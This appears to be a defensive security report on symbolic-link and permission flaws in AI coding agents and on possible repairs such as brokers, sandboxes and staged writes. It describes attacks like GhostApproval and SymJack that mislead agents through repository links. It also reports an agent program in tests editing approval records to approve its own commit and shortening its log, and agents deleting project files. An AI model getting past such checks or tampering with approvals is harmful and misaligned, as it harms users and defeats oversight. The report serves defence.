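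The replaced-folder test needs more than one run, since the program may win the race on any single run. Windows accepts more than one spelling of many file names, including short names kept for compatibility with old software. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that these could bypass rules for protected files, so a tester on Windows should try them alongside different capitalization.

The grid also needs ordinary files as controls, with one read and one write by each route, which adds six cases. Without these controls, a product that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Replacing the model with fixed responses, as in Li's test, would prevent the model's refusals from counting as passes.

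Published tests cover little of this grid, which has 288 cases for six products on one operating system. GhostApproval reported results for about seven of them: one write in each product and one read in Augment.

### How many products have failed?

The table below lists the results across products. Li's study is more about commands than paths, but it is relevant because the shell is one of the three ways an agent can reach a file.

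| Study | Date | Products and versions | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | September 2025 | Eight anonymised agents, versions withheld | Links that lead outside the workspace | 6 of the 7 with file tools |
| Ashkenazi and Tsukerman | 2026 | 15 products, versions not given | File-system flaws, including writes to protected files in the workspace | 43 reports, 9 CVEs |
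| Ashkenazi and Tsukerman | 2026 | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Antigravity; versions not given | Sandbox escapes | 13 reports, 1 CVE |
| Adversa AI | May 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.128, Gemini CLI 0.43.0, Cursor CLI 2026.05.20, Copilot CLI 1.0.51, Grok Build 0.1.216, Codex CLI 0.133.0 | A shell copy through a link | 6 of 6 |
| Wiz | February to July 2026 | Amazon Q language server before 1.69.0, Claude Code 2.1.42, Cursor before 3.0, Antigravity 1.19.6, Augment 0.754.3, Windsurf 1.9566 | A write through a link | 6 of 6 |
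| Li | November 2026 | Codex CLI 0.171.0, Gemini CLI 0.70.0, Qwen Code 0.28.3, Mistral Vibe 3.1.4, Roo Code 3.54.0; November builds of Cline, Continue and OpenCode | Allowed commands that break the policy | 8 of 8 |

The total of 43 file-system reports is probably one too high, because the figures for the individual products add up to 42.

The talk, Adversa AI and Wiz together name 18 different products with a file-system or link flaw, if the talk's "GitHub CLI" is the same product as Copilot CLI. Li's study adds four more whose command checks failed. These counts exclude the anonymised agents, which may be among the products already named.

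Counting CVEs would give a much lower total. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported six file-system flaws each in Claude Code and Codex, and none of them received a CVE. Five of the nine CVEs in that row were still reserved, with no public entry. The researchers say that the large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and they warn that an agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities.

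Advisory counts can mislead in the other direction too. Li counted 171 public advisories about ways to bypass shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw, and the other 58 were spread over ten products. OpenClaw may have more flaws than the other products, or its developers may publish more of the flaws they know about.

### What the counts can't show

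This table does not show that every coding agent has these flaws, because researchers chose the products and had reasons to choose ones that would fail. A company gains little attention from reporting that an agent handled links correctly. Wiz began with a product that had already failed and then tried others. The talk's tables list only products in which the speakers found something, so they don't show how many others the speakers tried. A8 is the only clean result for links in the table, and it comes from an academic study that published its whole grid of results.

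Even a random sample of six agents would leave considerable doubt about how common the flaw is. If only 61 per cent of all coding agents had it, six picked at random would all have it about one time in twenty. The products also share code, so their failures are not independent. Li traced a flaw found in both Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe to the same open-source parser.

"Six of six" also hides large differences between products. Li replayed 33 attacks from earlier advisories against each of the eight checkers. Continue allowed 6.1 per cent of them, while Cline and Qwen Code allowed 63.6 per cent. A table of this kind would count all three as failures, although Continue's users would have been much safer from old attacks. This is partly because Continue is more cautious. In another test, it asked for approval of 11 per cent of harmless read-only commands, compared with 2 per cent for Qwen Code.

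Versions become outdated within weeks. Adversa AI tested Codex CLI 0.133.0 in May 2026, and Li tested 0.171.0 in November. If OpenAI skipped no version numbers, that is 38 versions in six months, or more than one a week. Gemini CLI went from 0.43.0 to 0.70.0 over the same period. Wiz published its results five months after its first discovery, when several of the versions it listed were already out of date. The table covers only the versions tested, so a user can't tell from it whether today's version is safe.

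These problems limit what the results show, but separate groups using different methods over more than a year found related flaws in products from most of the best-known vendors. A buyer who knows nothing else about a coding agent should therefore assume that it mishandled some path form at some point, and ask the vendor for test results on the current version.

### Has anyone exploited these flaws?

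Demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but none of the studies in the table describes a victim. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that attackers had used GhostApproval against real users.

Counting entries in incident databases as attacks can overstate how many attacks have occurred. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classifies the flaw as an "AI incident" on the grounds that it directly leads to harm. But the entry's AI-written summary describes only what a malicious repository could do.

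There is better evidence of harm that occurs without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. One Cursor user reported that the agent had deleted 90 per cent of a project's files, including the `.git` folder, while running commands automatically. In another case, a bug in Cursor's edit tool emptied files after several edits in a row. Neither case involved a path that led to an unexpected file. The 290 reports also include Cursor's two letter-case flaws, which researchers demonstrated, so not every report represents a damaged machine.

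The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. The agent runs under the user's account, so a new login key or a changed settings file looks like the user's own work. An attacker could delete the symbolic link afterwards, and few developers keep logs that would show which path their agent requested and which file it changed.

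## Why do these weaknesses return after a fix?

The best-supported explanation for why link flaws keep returning is that a coding agent can reach the same file in many ways, and vendors often fix the flaw in only one of them. Claude Code is the clearest example because its changelog and advisories give dates and version numbers for more than a year of fixes. This record is long partly because of how much Anthropic publishes, so it does not show that Claude Code is less safe than products with shorter records.

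### Claude Code's history with links

In 2025, Claude Code could open a file through a symbolic link even if the user had denied it access to that file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) lists version 1.0.120, released on 19 September, as the fixed version. Four months later, Anthropic fixed a flaw with nearly the same description. According to GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), CVE-2026-25724 allowed Claude Code before version 2.1.7 to read a denied file through a symbolic link.

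The 2025 advisory says Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks" when it checked deny rules, while the 2026 advisory says it "failed to strictly enforce" them. The new wording may mean the later version checked symlinks in some cases and missed others, but neither advisory gives enough detail to confirm this.

The severity scores don't show whether the problem had become smaller. GitLab lists the 2025 flaw at 6.5. GitHub rated the 2026 flaw 2.3 (low), but NIST rated it 7.5 (high).

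The table combines the advisories with Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) and later release notes. Where an exact date is missing, it gives a range inferred from neighbouring versions or reports.

| Version | Date | What the fix covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.120 | 19 September 2025 | Deny rules for files reached through a link (CVE-2025-59829) |
| 2.1.7 | 14 January 2026 | Deny rules for files reached through a link (CVE-2026-25724) |
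| 2.1.32 | 5 February 2026 | A link warning in the edit dialog, according to Anthropic |
| 2.1.64 | 28 February to 4 March 2026 | Writes beneath a link that a sandboxed command had made (CVE-2026-39861) |
| 2.1.69 | 5 March 2026 | New files beneath a linked folder in accept-edits mode |
| 2.1.89 | 1 April 2026 | Allow rules for files reached through a link |
| 2.1.129 | 18 April to 26 May 2026 | Some approval prompts for shell copies through a link |
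| 2.1.163 | By July 2026 | Links during Git worktree operations |
| 2.1.205 | 2026 | Deletions through a link when the program removes a worktree on Windows |
| Not given | 9 November 2026 | Copy and move commands that give the program's full path |

Apart from the two deny-rule flaws, each row concerns a different operation or a different part of the permission system. Versions 2.1.64 and 2.1.69, released at most five days apart, both fixed flaws involving a link among a file's parent folders. The earlier fix covered links that a sandboxed command had made, and the later one covered a mode that accepts edits automatically.

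Worktrees also needed more than one fix. After the fix in 2.1.163, Anthropic found that removing a worktree on Windows could delete files outside it if the worktree contained a link to a folder. The release notes copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* list the fix for this bug.

Adversa AI found that the change to shell copies in version 2.1.129 was only partial. A November 2026 report said that version 2.1.322 of Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid a link's target. In the test behind that report, which 송 describes, the extension asked to write a file in a folder that appeared to be in the workspace but was a link to a location outside it. The prompt showed only the path relative to the workspace, while the command-line version resolves the link and shows the real destination.

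The extension has more than 30 million installations. The article relies on two security news sites and one researcher's test, which is weaker evidence than an advisory. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give the resolved path for writes outside the working directories. If the researcher is right, this is not true of the extension.

The researcher also pointed out that in some permission modes the agent can rename files in the workspace without asking, so a user can't rely on remembering which names are links.

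### When did the edit dialog begin to warn about links?

Wiz reported its GhostApproval finding to Anthropic on 14 February 2026 and lists version 2.1.42, released the day before, as affected. Anthropic replied in July that the edit dialog had included a link warning since version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report. The two statements can't both be true if they describe the same prompt.

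The changelog is inconclusive. Its entry for 2.1.32 lists a new model, a feature for teams of agents and various small fixes, but no link warning. That omission is weak evidence, because the changelog leaves out other link fixes too. The entries for 1.0.120 and 2.1.7 each describe some other security fix, and version 2.1.64 has no entry.

An entry from 19 February may help reconcile the two accounts. In version 2.1.49, Anthropic changed the prompts for "path safety and working directory blocks" to give the reason for the restriction instead of showing "a bare prompt with no context". The program may have detected links since 2.1.32 but not always explained the problem on screen until 2.1.49, though this is a guess, since the entry does not mention links.

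The warning may also have covered only some targets, as the later change for shell copies did. Wiz says versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn before writes to sensitive files, so the dispute is about when the warning was added. Repeating Wiz's test on 2.1.31, 2.1.32, 2.1.42 and 2.1.49 would probably settle it.

The advisory for CVE-2026-39861 describes a different flaw from GhostApproval, though some press reports have connected the two. In the advisory, a sandboxed command created the link and Claude Code wrote without asking. In GhostApproval, which Wiz reported, the link came with the repository and Claude Code did ask before writing. Wiz lists CVEs for Amazon Q and Cursor but none for Claude Code. The confusion is understandable because Claude Code version 2.1.42 had both flaws.

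### Does this happen in other products?

Cursor is the next clearest example. It fixed its protection of the `.git` folder in version 2.5 but had to fix it again in version 3.0.0, because the protection depended on the folder's name.

In two other Cursor cases, the same mistake appeared in more than one place, but neither case involved a weakness returning after a fix. The letter-case error affected both the editor and the command-line agent. Cursor declined Adversa AI's SymJack report as a duplicate but acknowledged that it described another way to exploit the known link flaw. Cursor published the CVE for the flaw Wiz had found only on 5 June, after Adversa AI's article, so the article can't be used to determine whether that fix also covered the command-line agent.

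Codex has a related history with Git. OpenAI released a fix in version 0.95.0, before it published the three CVEs for Git helpers in September 2026. These cases make it unlikely that the pattern comes only from Anthropic's publishing habits.

### Many routes to the same file

Suppose Ana forbids the agent from accessing `/home/ana/lists/shopping.txt`, but her workspace still contains the link to it. The agent could try to reach the file through its read tool, its edit tool, a shell copy, a search command or the editor extension. If each route has its own check, a correct check on one route doesn't protect the file on the others.

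Adversa AI found this arrangement when it traced the SymJack attack through Claude Code. Besides the file tools' warnings and the shell prompt, three other controls failed to resolve the link. The workspace trust dialog applied to the whole session, not to a particular write. The file appeared to be a video, so the model copied it without reading it. When Claude Code next started, it accepted project settings that allowed new servers to run.

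Anthropic's later changes fit this explanation. In April 2026, version 2.1.98 added a permission prompt before certain search commands read a file of search patterns from outside the working directory. Version 2.1.113 extended deny rules to commands launched through another program. As late as 9 November, Anthropic had to extend the path checks on copy and move commands to cases where the model wrote out the program's full path. Until then, the checks had depended on how the model wrote the program's name, even when the command acted on the same file.

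Version 2.1.113 also fixed a problem with links that come with macOS, where `/etc` and `/tmp` point to folders inside `/private`. Claude Code now treats those `/private` paths as dangerous targets for deletion, which implies that a rule allowing deletions previously covered them without this protection.

Claude Code's source is not public, but the editor Zed's is. In *agent*, Brandt describes a change that makes Zed's agent ask for permission when a link leads outside the workspace. The change modified the copy, create, delete and edit tools separately, changing 337 to 478 lines in each tool's file. These totals may include tests, and the tools may share a function that resolves the path. Even then, each tool would have to call that function, and if a developer overlooks one, that tool can still follow a link outside the workspace without asking.

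The changelog lists the routes and the Zed change shows how the work is divided, which is direct evidence for this explanation. If the explanation holds, the next flaws are likely to appear where vendors add new tools, commands or interfaces. Someone has to connect each addition to the path check, and an omission may go unnoticed until a researcher tests it with a link.

### Fixes that cover only the reported case

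A vendor might also fix the case described in a report without fixing the function that caused it. The two deny-rule flaws look like examples of this, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* says its researchers could not find version 1.0.120 or its code changes in the public repository, so they could not identify which functions Anthropic had changed.

The dates of Anthropic's fixes are some indirect evidence that its deny and allow rules used separate code. Anthropic repaired deny rules in January 2026 but did not make allow rules check a link's target until 1 April, 77 days later. If every rule had received its path from one shared function, repairing that function would probably have fixed both. Anthropic may instead have deliberately made only deny rules stricter, but this is less likely, because an allow rule that ignores the target can approve a write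 to a file the user never meant to include.

A series of flaws in how Claude Code starts MCP servers also fits this pattern. According to Adversa AI, a repository could once start its own servers before the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111 by delaying the servers until the user had accepted. In May 2026, Adversa AI showed that four agents, including Claude Code, started a project's servers as soon as the user accepted the dialog. It then published SymJack, an attack in which the agent wrote the server settings after the user had already trusted the folder.

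The fix in 1.0.111 stopped the reported attack by changing when the servers started, but project settings could still enable them, which was the condition behind the attack. Adversa AI has an interest in presenting its findings as part of a larger failure, but the sequence it describes is specific enough to check.

A narrow fix may still be the right first step because it reaches users quickly, while a change to a shared function can break legitimate work in untested parts of the program. The risk is that the vendor then closes the report without looking for the same error elsewhere. Public advisories rarely show whether the vendor looked, so this explanation has good circumstantial support but no direct proof for Claude Code.

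### Links that users need

Refusing every symbolic link would prevent many of these flaws, but it would also break ordinary setups. Claude Code's changelog shows that people use links for their settings, skills and projects. Anthropic has repaired the following problems for them:

- In version 1.0.61, it corrected how the program resolved settings files that were links.
- In 2.0.62, it removed duplicate commands that appeared when a user had linked the `.claude` folder in their home directory to a project.
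- In 2.1.50, it restored saved sessions that disappeared when the working directory involved a link.

The sessions went missing from the user's view because the program resolved their storage path at different times during startup. It could save a session under one name and then look for it under another. In a permission check, the same kind of mismatch can cause a security flaw by letting the agent reach the wrong file.

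Resolving a path can also cause problems. In version 2.1.0, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from hanging on certain special files by skipping link resolution for them. This may have been safe, but every exception is another case developers must remember when they change the check.

Zed also chose to ask the user about links that lead outside the workspace rather than ban them, so there is good evidence that vendors have to support links. There is no evidence that this need caused any particular flaw in the table to return, but it probably makes a complete fix harder, because the program has to distinguish wanted links from unwanted ones instead of refusing them all.

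### Fast releases

Anthropic releases Claude Code very often. Version 2.1.0 appeared on 7 January 2026, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded version 2.1.335 on 3 December. This is about one version number a day, although the changelog skips some. Releases can also be large. Version 2.1.0 contained 1,096 commits (saved sets of changes), according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents*.

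So many changes give developers many chances to undo an old fix or add a route without a check. If rapid changes often undid old fixes, some of the link fixes should be repairs of regressions, where a recent version broke something that used to work. Anthropic's changelog labels some problems as regressions, such as a broken paste function and a display fault, but not those behind the link fixes in 2.1.69 or 2.1.89. However, Anthropic may not label every regression, and the changelog omits some security fixes.

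Fast releases also shorten how long users are exposed to a known flaw if the vendor prioritizes the repair, but vendors do not always do so. In the GhostApproval study, Wiz waited 83 days for AWS to deploy its fix and 85 days for Google to do the same.

The idea that fast releases cause these flaws to return is plausible but remains conjecture. None of the available studies compares how often flaws return in products with fast and slow release schedules, which a proper test would require.

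### The same design in different products

Adversa AI attributes SymJack to four design choices shared by every product it tested. Each product treated the project's instruction file as trusted, let the model use a shell that bypassed the file tools' checks, built the approval prompt from the command's text, and started MCP servers listed in a configuration file. The attack needed only these features, so it worked in every product.

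This is why a flaw found in one agent so often appears in the next, and why one vendor's repair doesn't fix the others' products. To a user who switches products, the old weakness seems to have returned, even though no vendor has undone a fix.

The similarity is well established, but the teams may not have made these choices independently. Some of the similarity comes from imitation and shared code. Cursor deliberately supported hooks in Claude Code's format, and Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe used the same open-source parser. Companies that compete for the same users also copy each other's features.

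The same thing can happen within one company. If the November report about Claude Code's extension is correct, Anthropic improved the prompt in the terminal and left an older one in the editor. Separate teams may maintain the two interfaces, or one team may have overlooked the extension, but no public information shows which.

### Code written by models

Language models may repeat the mistake when they write file-handling code. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three Python programs once each, which produced nine scripts. The first program watched a folder, sorted new files into subfolders by type and added the time to their names. The second collected product information from websites, and the third sent emails from a template.

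Kahn and Hastings then asked Claude Code to review the scripts. It reported that all three folder-watching programs had a symbolic-link weakness and accepted destination folders from a configuration file without checking where they led. The researchers suggest that the models use similar patterns for similar tasks and so produce similar flaws.

The review method makes these results uncertain. The researchers told Claude Code to list no more than five problems in each script, and it listed the maximum of 45 for nine scripts. It may have included weak findings to reach the limit. Nobody checked the findings by hand or tried to exploit them.

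The symbolic link finding in particular needs testing. Claude Code attributed the weakness to Python's standard function for moving files, but that function normally moves the link itself and leaves its target alone. A link among the destination folders could still send a file to the wrong place, so the weakness may be real, but the study doesn't demonstrate it.

The prompts also imitated office workers who wanted a quick script and did not mention security. A professional developer asking a model for a path check would give different instructions and probably test the result. Three short programs from 2026 are weak evidence about the code in a commercial coding agent.

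If models tend to omit link checks, vendors that use those models to write new tools could add the same flaw each time. A careful reviewer or a shared path function could prevent that. But this explanation has the least evidence of all. No advisory for the Claude Code or Cursor flaws attributes the error to generated code, and human programmers made the same mistake long before language models existed.

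## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

The simplest repair is to resolve each path before deciding whether to allow access, and to show the resolved path in the approval prompt. This stops simple link attacks, but a shell command may bypass the check, a link may change after the check, and an approval may still apply after the file it covered is gone. Stronger repairs close those gaps but have greater drawbacks, and the strongest prevent an agent from doing some ordinary work.

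Most of the measurements come from Commey, whose prototype is called Zero-Trust Agent Cells. It combines all of these repairs except staging, which holds changes back until the user reviews them. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against the prototype, then removed its defences singly or in pairs to see which further attacks succeeded.

### Resolve the path and show the result

The prototype applies its rules to the resolved path and shows that path to the reviewer. When a test requested to read a link with a harmless name, the prompt showed the name of the protected file the link pointed to. Without this step, five more attacks succeeded, including reads of a secret through a symbolic link and a hard link.

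Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) also warns that a program must resolve symbolic links before it validates a path. The warning concerns Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which has the same problem as a coding agent when it opens a user's folder.

Resolving a path takes very little time. In the prototype, a request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds and reading a small file took about the same, so the path check added no noticeable delay. The greater burden is on the programmer, who has to handle missing files, hard links and the links that users rely on.

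### Send every route through one check

Shell commands that bypassed the file tools' checks contributed to 77 of the 290 misuse reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. (Some reports had several causes.) The researchers argue that better filters can't solve this, because many commands can have the same effect and a single command can have many effects.

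In Commey's prototype, the agent acts only through a broker, a separate program that opens files, starts programs and makes network requests for it. The broker also converts its path rules into a sandbox profile for each program it starts, so a script faces the same rules as a direct file request. Commey compared the broker's decisions with the sandbox's on 52 combinations of path and access type, and they differed in only three, all intended. When Commey removed the path rules from the sandbox but still confined programs to the workspace, seven more attacks succeeded.

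The disadvantage is that this sandbox can't pause a program to request the user's approval, so it blocks anything the broker would hold for approval. Ana could approve an edit to a protected settings file if the agent requested it through the broker directly, but a script that tried to make the same edit would fail.

Commercial products still have separate controls for some routes. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's permission profiles cover sandboxed commands on the user's machine, while MCP servers, app connectors and commands the user has allowed to run outside the sandbox have their own controls. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetch tools by default, and blocks them from writing to `.git` or anywhere outside the project.

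### Open the file without following links

A program can defeat most check-to-use races by changing how it opens the file. On Unix-like systems, the call `openat` can open a file or folder by name inside a folder that the program already has open. With the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, the call fails if that name is a symbolic link. The flag covers only the last component of a path, so the program has to open the folders in the path one at a time.

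This doesn't have to break links that users want. For example, if Ana's workspace has a link called `soups` that points to `winter/soups` in the same workspace, the prototype first resolves the path, then opens `winter` and `soups` in turn. The resolved path contains no links, so any link the prototype finds while opening it must have been added after the check, and the prototype can safely refuse it.

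For a read, the prototype also compares the file's identity number with the one it recorded during the check. For a write, it puts the new text in a temporary file and renames that file over the old one. Renaming replaces a link at the destination instead of following it. It also separates hard links, so after such a write to `recipes/budget.txt`, `lists/budget.txt` would keep its old text. That protects the outside file, though Ana may have wanted both files to change.

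Since version 5.6, released in 2020, Linux has offered `openat2`, which can resolve a whole path in one call. Its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option makes the call fail if the path leaves the starting folder at any point, whether through a link or a parent-directory step. Relative links that stay inside the folder still work, but links written as absolute paths fail even when their target is inside, which may inconvenience some users. The option doesn't detect hard links. macOS and Windows have no `openat2`, so a product that supports all three systems needs separate code.

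In Commey's race trials, a ban on starting further processes worked as well as opening folders one at a time. But the ban is much more disruptive, because build tools constantly start other programs. An ordinary coding agent should therefore open folders one at a time, even if it can't adopt the ban.

The prototype still has some gaps. It identifies programs and their working folders by path. Its argument about writes also depends on nothing outside the system changing the workspace during a request, but Ana's own editor could change it then.

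### Tie the approval to the file

Commey first tied each approval to the exact text of the request. In a test, the agent asked to read a link to a harmless certificate, and the reviewer approved. A script then pointed the link at a file of secrets, and the agent presented the approval again. The broker accepted the approval because the text of the request had not changed.

The same thing happened with Git. After the reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo, the agent staged a second file, and the commit included both changes.

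An object-bound approval prevents this by recording what the request referred to as well as what it said:

```
faulty:   if request matches the approved request: run it

correct:  object = resolve(request) again
          if request and object both match the approval,
             and it is unused and less than ten minutes old: run it
          else: ask
```

A write request includes the new content, and the object for a commit includes the repository's current state and the changes waiting to be committed. The approval is also valid only for the agent that requested it. When Commey removed the approval's link to the object but kept its link to the exact request, two more attacks succeeded.

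The binding is incomplete for some Git commands because it omits other branches and workspace files that are not part of the commit. Commey therefore does not claim the same guarantee for an approved merge or reset.

Single-use approvals also mean more prompts. The prototype prompted for approval eight times in 46 ordinary operations. At that rate, an agent would reach 50 prompts after roughly 290 operations, and Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands by their 50th prompt. Commey chose the mix of operations, so real projects may need more or fewer prompts. The study used a simulated reviewer that approved everything, and it didn't measure fatigue.

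### Confine the agent program as well

The repairs above depend on the agent program to apply them faithfully. Commey instead treats that program as attacker-controlled and runs it in its own sandbox, called a cell. The program can load its own code, read file metadata and a private signing key, and connect to the broker. It can't read the contents of the workspace, use the network or start another program.

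The broker handles each request in six steps:

1. It verifies the signature, so that one agent can't act as another or repeat an old request.
2. It resolves the request to a particular file, program or network address.
3. It decides under the policy whether to allow, refuse or hold the request.
4. If the policy calls for approval, it waits for the reviewer.
5. It carries out the request on the resolved object.
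6. It records the outcome in a signed log.

The default policy has 26 path rules. They require approval to read or write likely credentials and to write known hand-off files, and they block writes to `.git`. Writes to other workspace files need no approval.

Commey compared this system with two simpler ones. The first was a tool allowlist, which permits certain paths, Git commands and network hosts. The second added a command sandbox like those in current products, which lets programs read anything but write only in the workspace and a temporary folder.

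| Kind of attack | Number | Allowlist: successes | Allowlist and command sandbox: successes | Full system: successes | Full system: held for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Program execution | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Hand-off files | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
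| Direct action by the agent program | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The agent program needs its own sandbox. When Commey removed that sandbox and kept the broker, all ten direct attacks succeeded. In these attacks, the agent program read a login key, approved its own commit by editing the approval records, and shortened the log.

Both attacks that succeeded against the full system disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted server. Anthropic had a related problem in Claude Cowork. Its network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service but did not check whose account received the files, so an outside researcher could send them to another account. This is another form of the path problem, because approving the address did not determine where the data ended up. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

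The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of current products. The two simpler systems that stood in for them had neither signed requests nor approvals, so they could not stop the 11 attacks on those features. Excluding those 11, the command sandbox still failed to stop 45 of 63 attacks. Real products also ask the user about some actions, which the stand-ins never did. In the full system, removing approvals let 18 more attacks succeed, more than removing any other defence did.

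For the same reason, the figure of two successful attacks depends on the reviewer. Commey counts an attack held for review as contained. If a tired reviewer approved all 14 held attacks, as many as 16 attacks might succeed.

The suite also included ten attacks based on publicly disclosed incidents, including GhostApproval. The allowlist stopped none of them, the command sandbox stopped four, and the full system blocked seven and held the other three for review. Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the affected products.

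### What the broker breaks

The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations. The three it failed were starting a subprocess, creating a virtual environment, and reading a project's environment settings from Python. It completed four of seven longer workflows, failing on a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a Git command that commits every changed file. The two simpler systems completed every operation and workflow.

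The workflow result is more useful because a developer needs the whole job to finish. Python programmers routinely create virtual environments and run builds, so an agent that can't do either would frustrate most of them. Commey calls the ban on new processes blunt and suggests that it could be relaxed on Linux, which can guarantee that every descendant of a program stops when the request ends.

The delay matters much less. Each request takes about 4 milliseconds, almost all of it spent writing a disk record that prevents old requests from being repeated. Programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the system. A model often takes seconds to choose its next step, so Ana wouldn't notice the delay. It might become noticeable if several agents shared one broker, because the broker handles one request at a time.

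A Linux version would need a different sandbox design because Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can reach, can't exclude particular files in a folder it has allowed. According to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026), Cursor handles a similar problem by showing the agent a layered copy of the workspace in which unreadable substitutes replace the forbidden files. Finding and replacing those files is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox.

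### Flaws in the broker itself

Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building the tests and reviewing the code, none of which the existing attacks had exposed. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, which the prototype is meant to prevent. Two were the approval flaws, and four others involved a swapped folder, a renamed folder, the letter case of a new file and a hard link.

In the seventh, the broker copied a file's name into a sandbox profile without marking it as plain text, so a crafted name could become part of the rules and widen what the sandbox allowed. The eighth was an ordinary bug in which a setting meant to stop Git from running outside programs also broke its normal display of changes.

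Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each. These eight are the strongest reason to treat the score of two in 74 with caution, because Commey was looking for exactly this mistake and still made it seven times. Commey also reports repeatedly finding new ways to reach the same file while extending the suite.

The study has other limits. One person designed the system, wrote the attacks and judged the results. The tests used one small Python project on a Mac, and scripts sent the requests instead of a real coding agent, so the results can't show whether an agent would work well with the broker over a full day.

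### Stage the changes

YoloFS, the Linux file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026), lets the agent work freely and keeps its changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. When the agent changes `soup.txt`, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and edits the copy. The agent sees the new version at the usual path, while the original stays unchanged.

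YoloFS records every change in a journal. At the end, Ana sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit anything, so a new login key would have no effect before she reviewed it, unlike in the products that wrote changes first and offered an Undo button afterwards.

Some actions, such as reading a secret, can't be undone. YoloFS handles these with path permissions, and it can pause a program during an access to ask the user. The prompt shows the file and the operation instead of the command. Since a file system acts after the operating system has followed any links, the prompt should also show the target of any link.

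The researchers tested whether an agent could correct its own mistakes if YoloFS showed it what each command had changed. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the harm occurred in 10 tasks, and in the remaining one the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the harm in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

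Those three cases matter most for security. In one, a setup script replaced two configuration files, and the agent judged the new contents safe and expected. An attacker who disguises a harmful write as a routine settings change would want the agent to make the same judgement. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made strange changes easier to notice.

A second test used 112 simple file tasks, some of which involved links that led outside the project.

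| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interactions with the user, but Codex asked just as rarely with its ordinary sandbox. The count covers only points where the agent had to wait for the user, so it appears to exclude the final review. The test program also allowed every request and turned off repeat prompts where it could. The figures therefore measure how often an agent would interrupt Ana, but not whether she would catch a bad change.

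Staging in YoloFS adds little delay. Reads and writes of a large file ran within 2 per cent of normal speed. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only notable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Installation is the greater obstacle, because YoloFS is a Linux kernel file system that most developers would have to add themselves.

Its connection to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini runs each agent command inside the staged view, and the researchers told the agents to use shell commands in the 112 tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about edits made through the built-in file tools, which would also need to run inside the staged view. Ana would also have to read the final list of changes, and she might skim a list of 200 files as readily as she clicks through prompts.

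### What vendors report about their sandboxes

Vendors have mostly measured how often agents interrupt users. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems now use the sandbox.

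OpenAI has described the problem but published no comparable figure. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users previously had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI considered several existing Windows security features, including Windows Sandbox. Cursor instead runs its Linux sandbox inside Windows, because it found the native features better suited to browsers than to developers' tools.

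Fewer prompts are a real benefit, but neither Anthropic nor Cursor reports how many attacks its sandbox stopped, or whether the prompts it eliminated were for harmless actions. OpenAI warns in its documentation that after an agent changes a file inside the sandbox, other tools may run that file outside it.

Sandboxes also interrupt work. Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands until the company changed the error messages to name the restriction. In the YoloFS study, 41 of the 290 reports involved a sandbox that blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside its boundary. The researchers say that repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox push people to turn it off.

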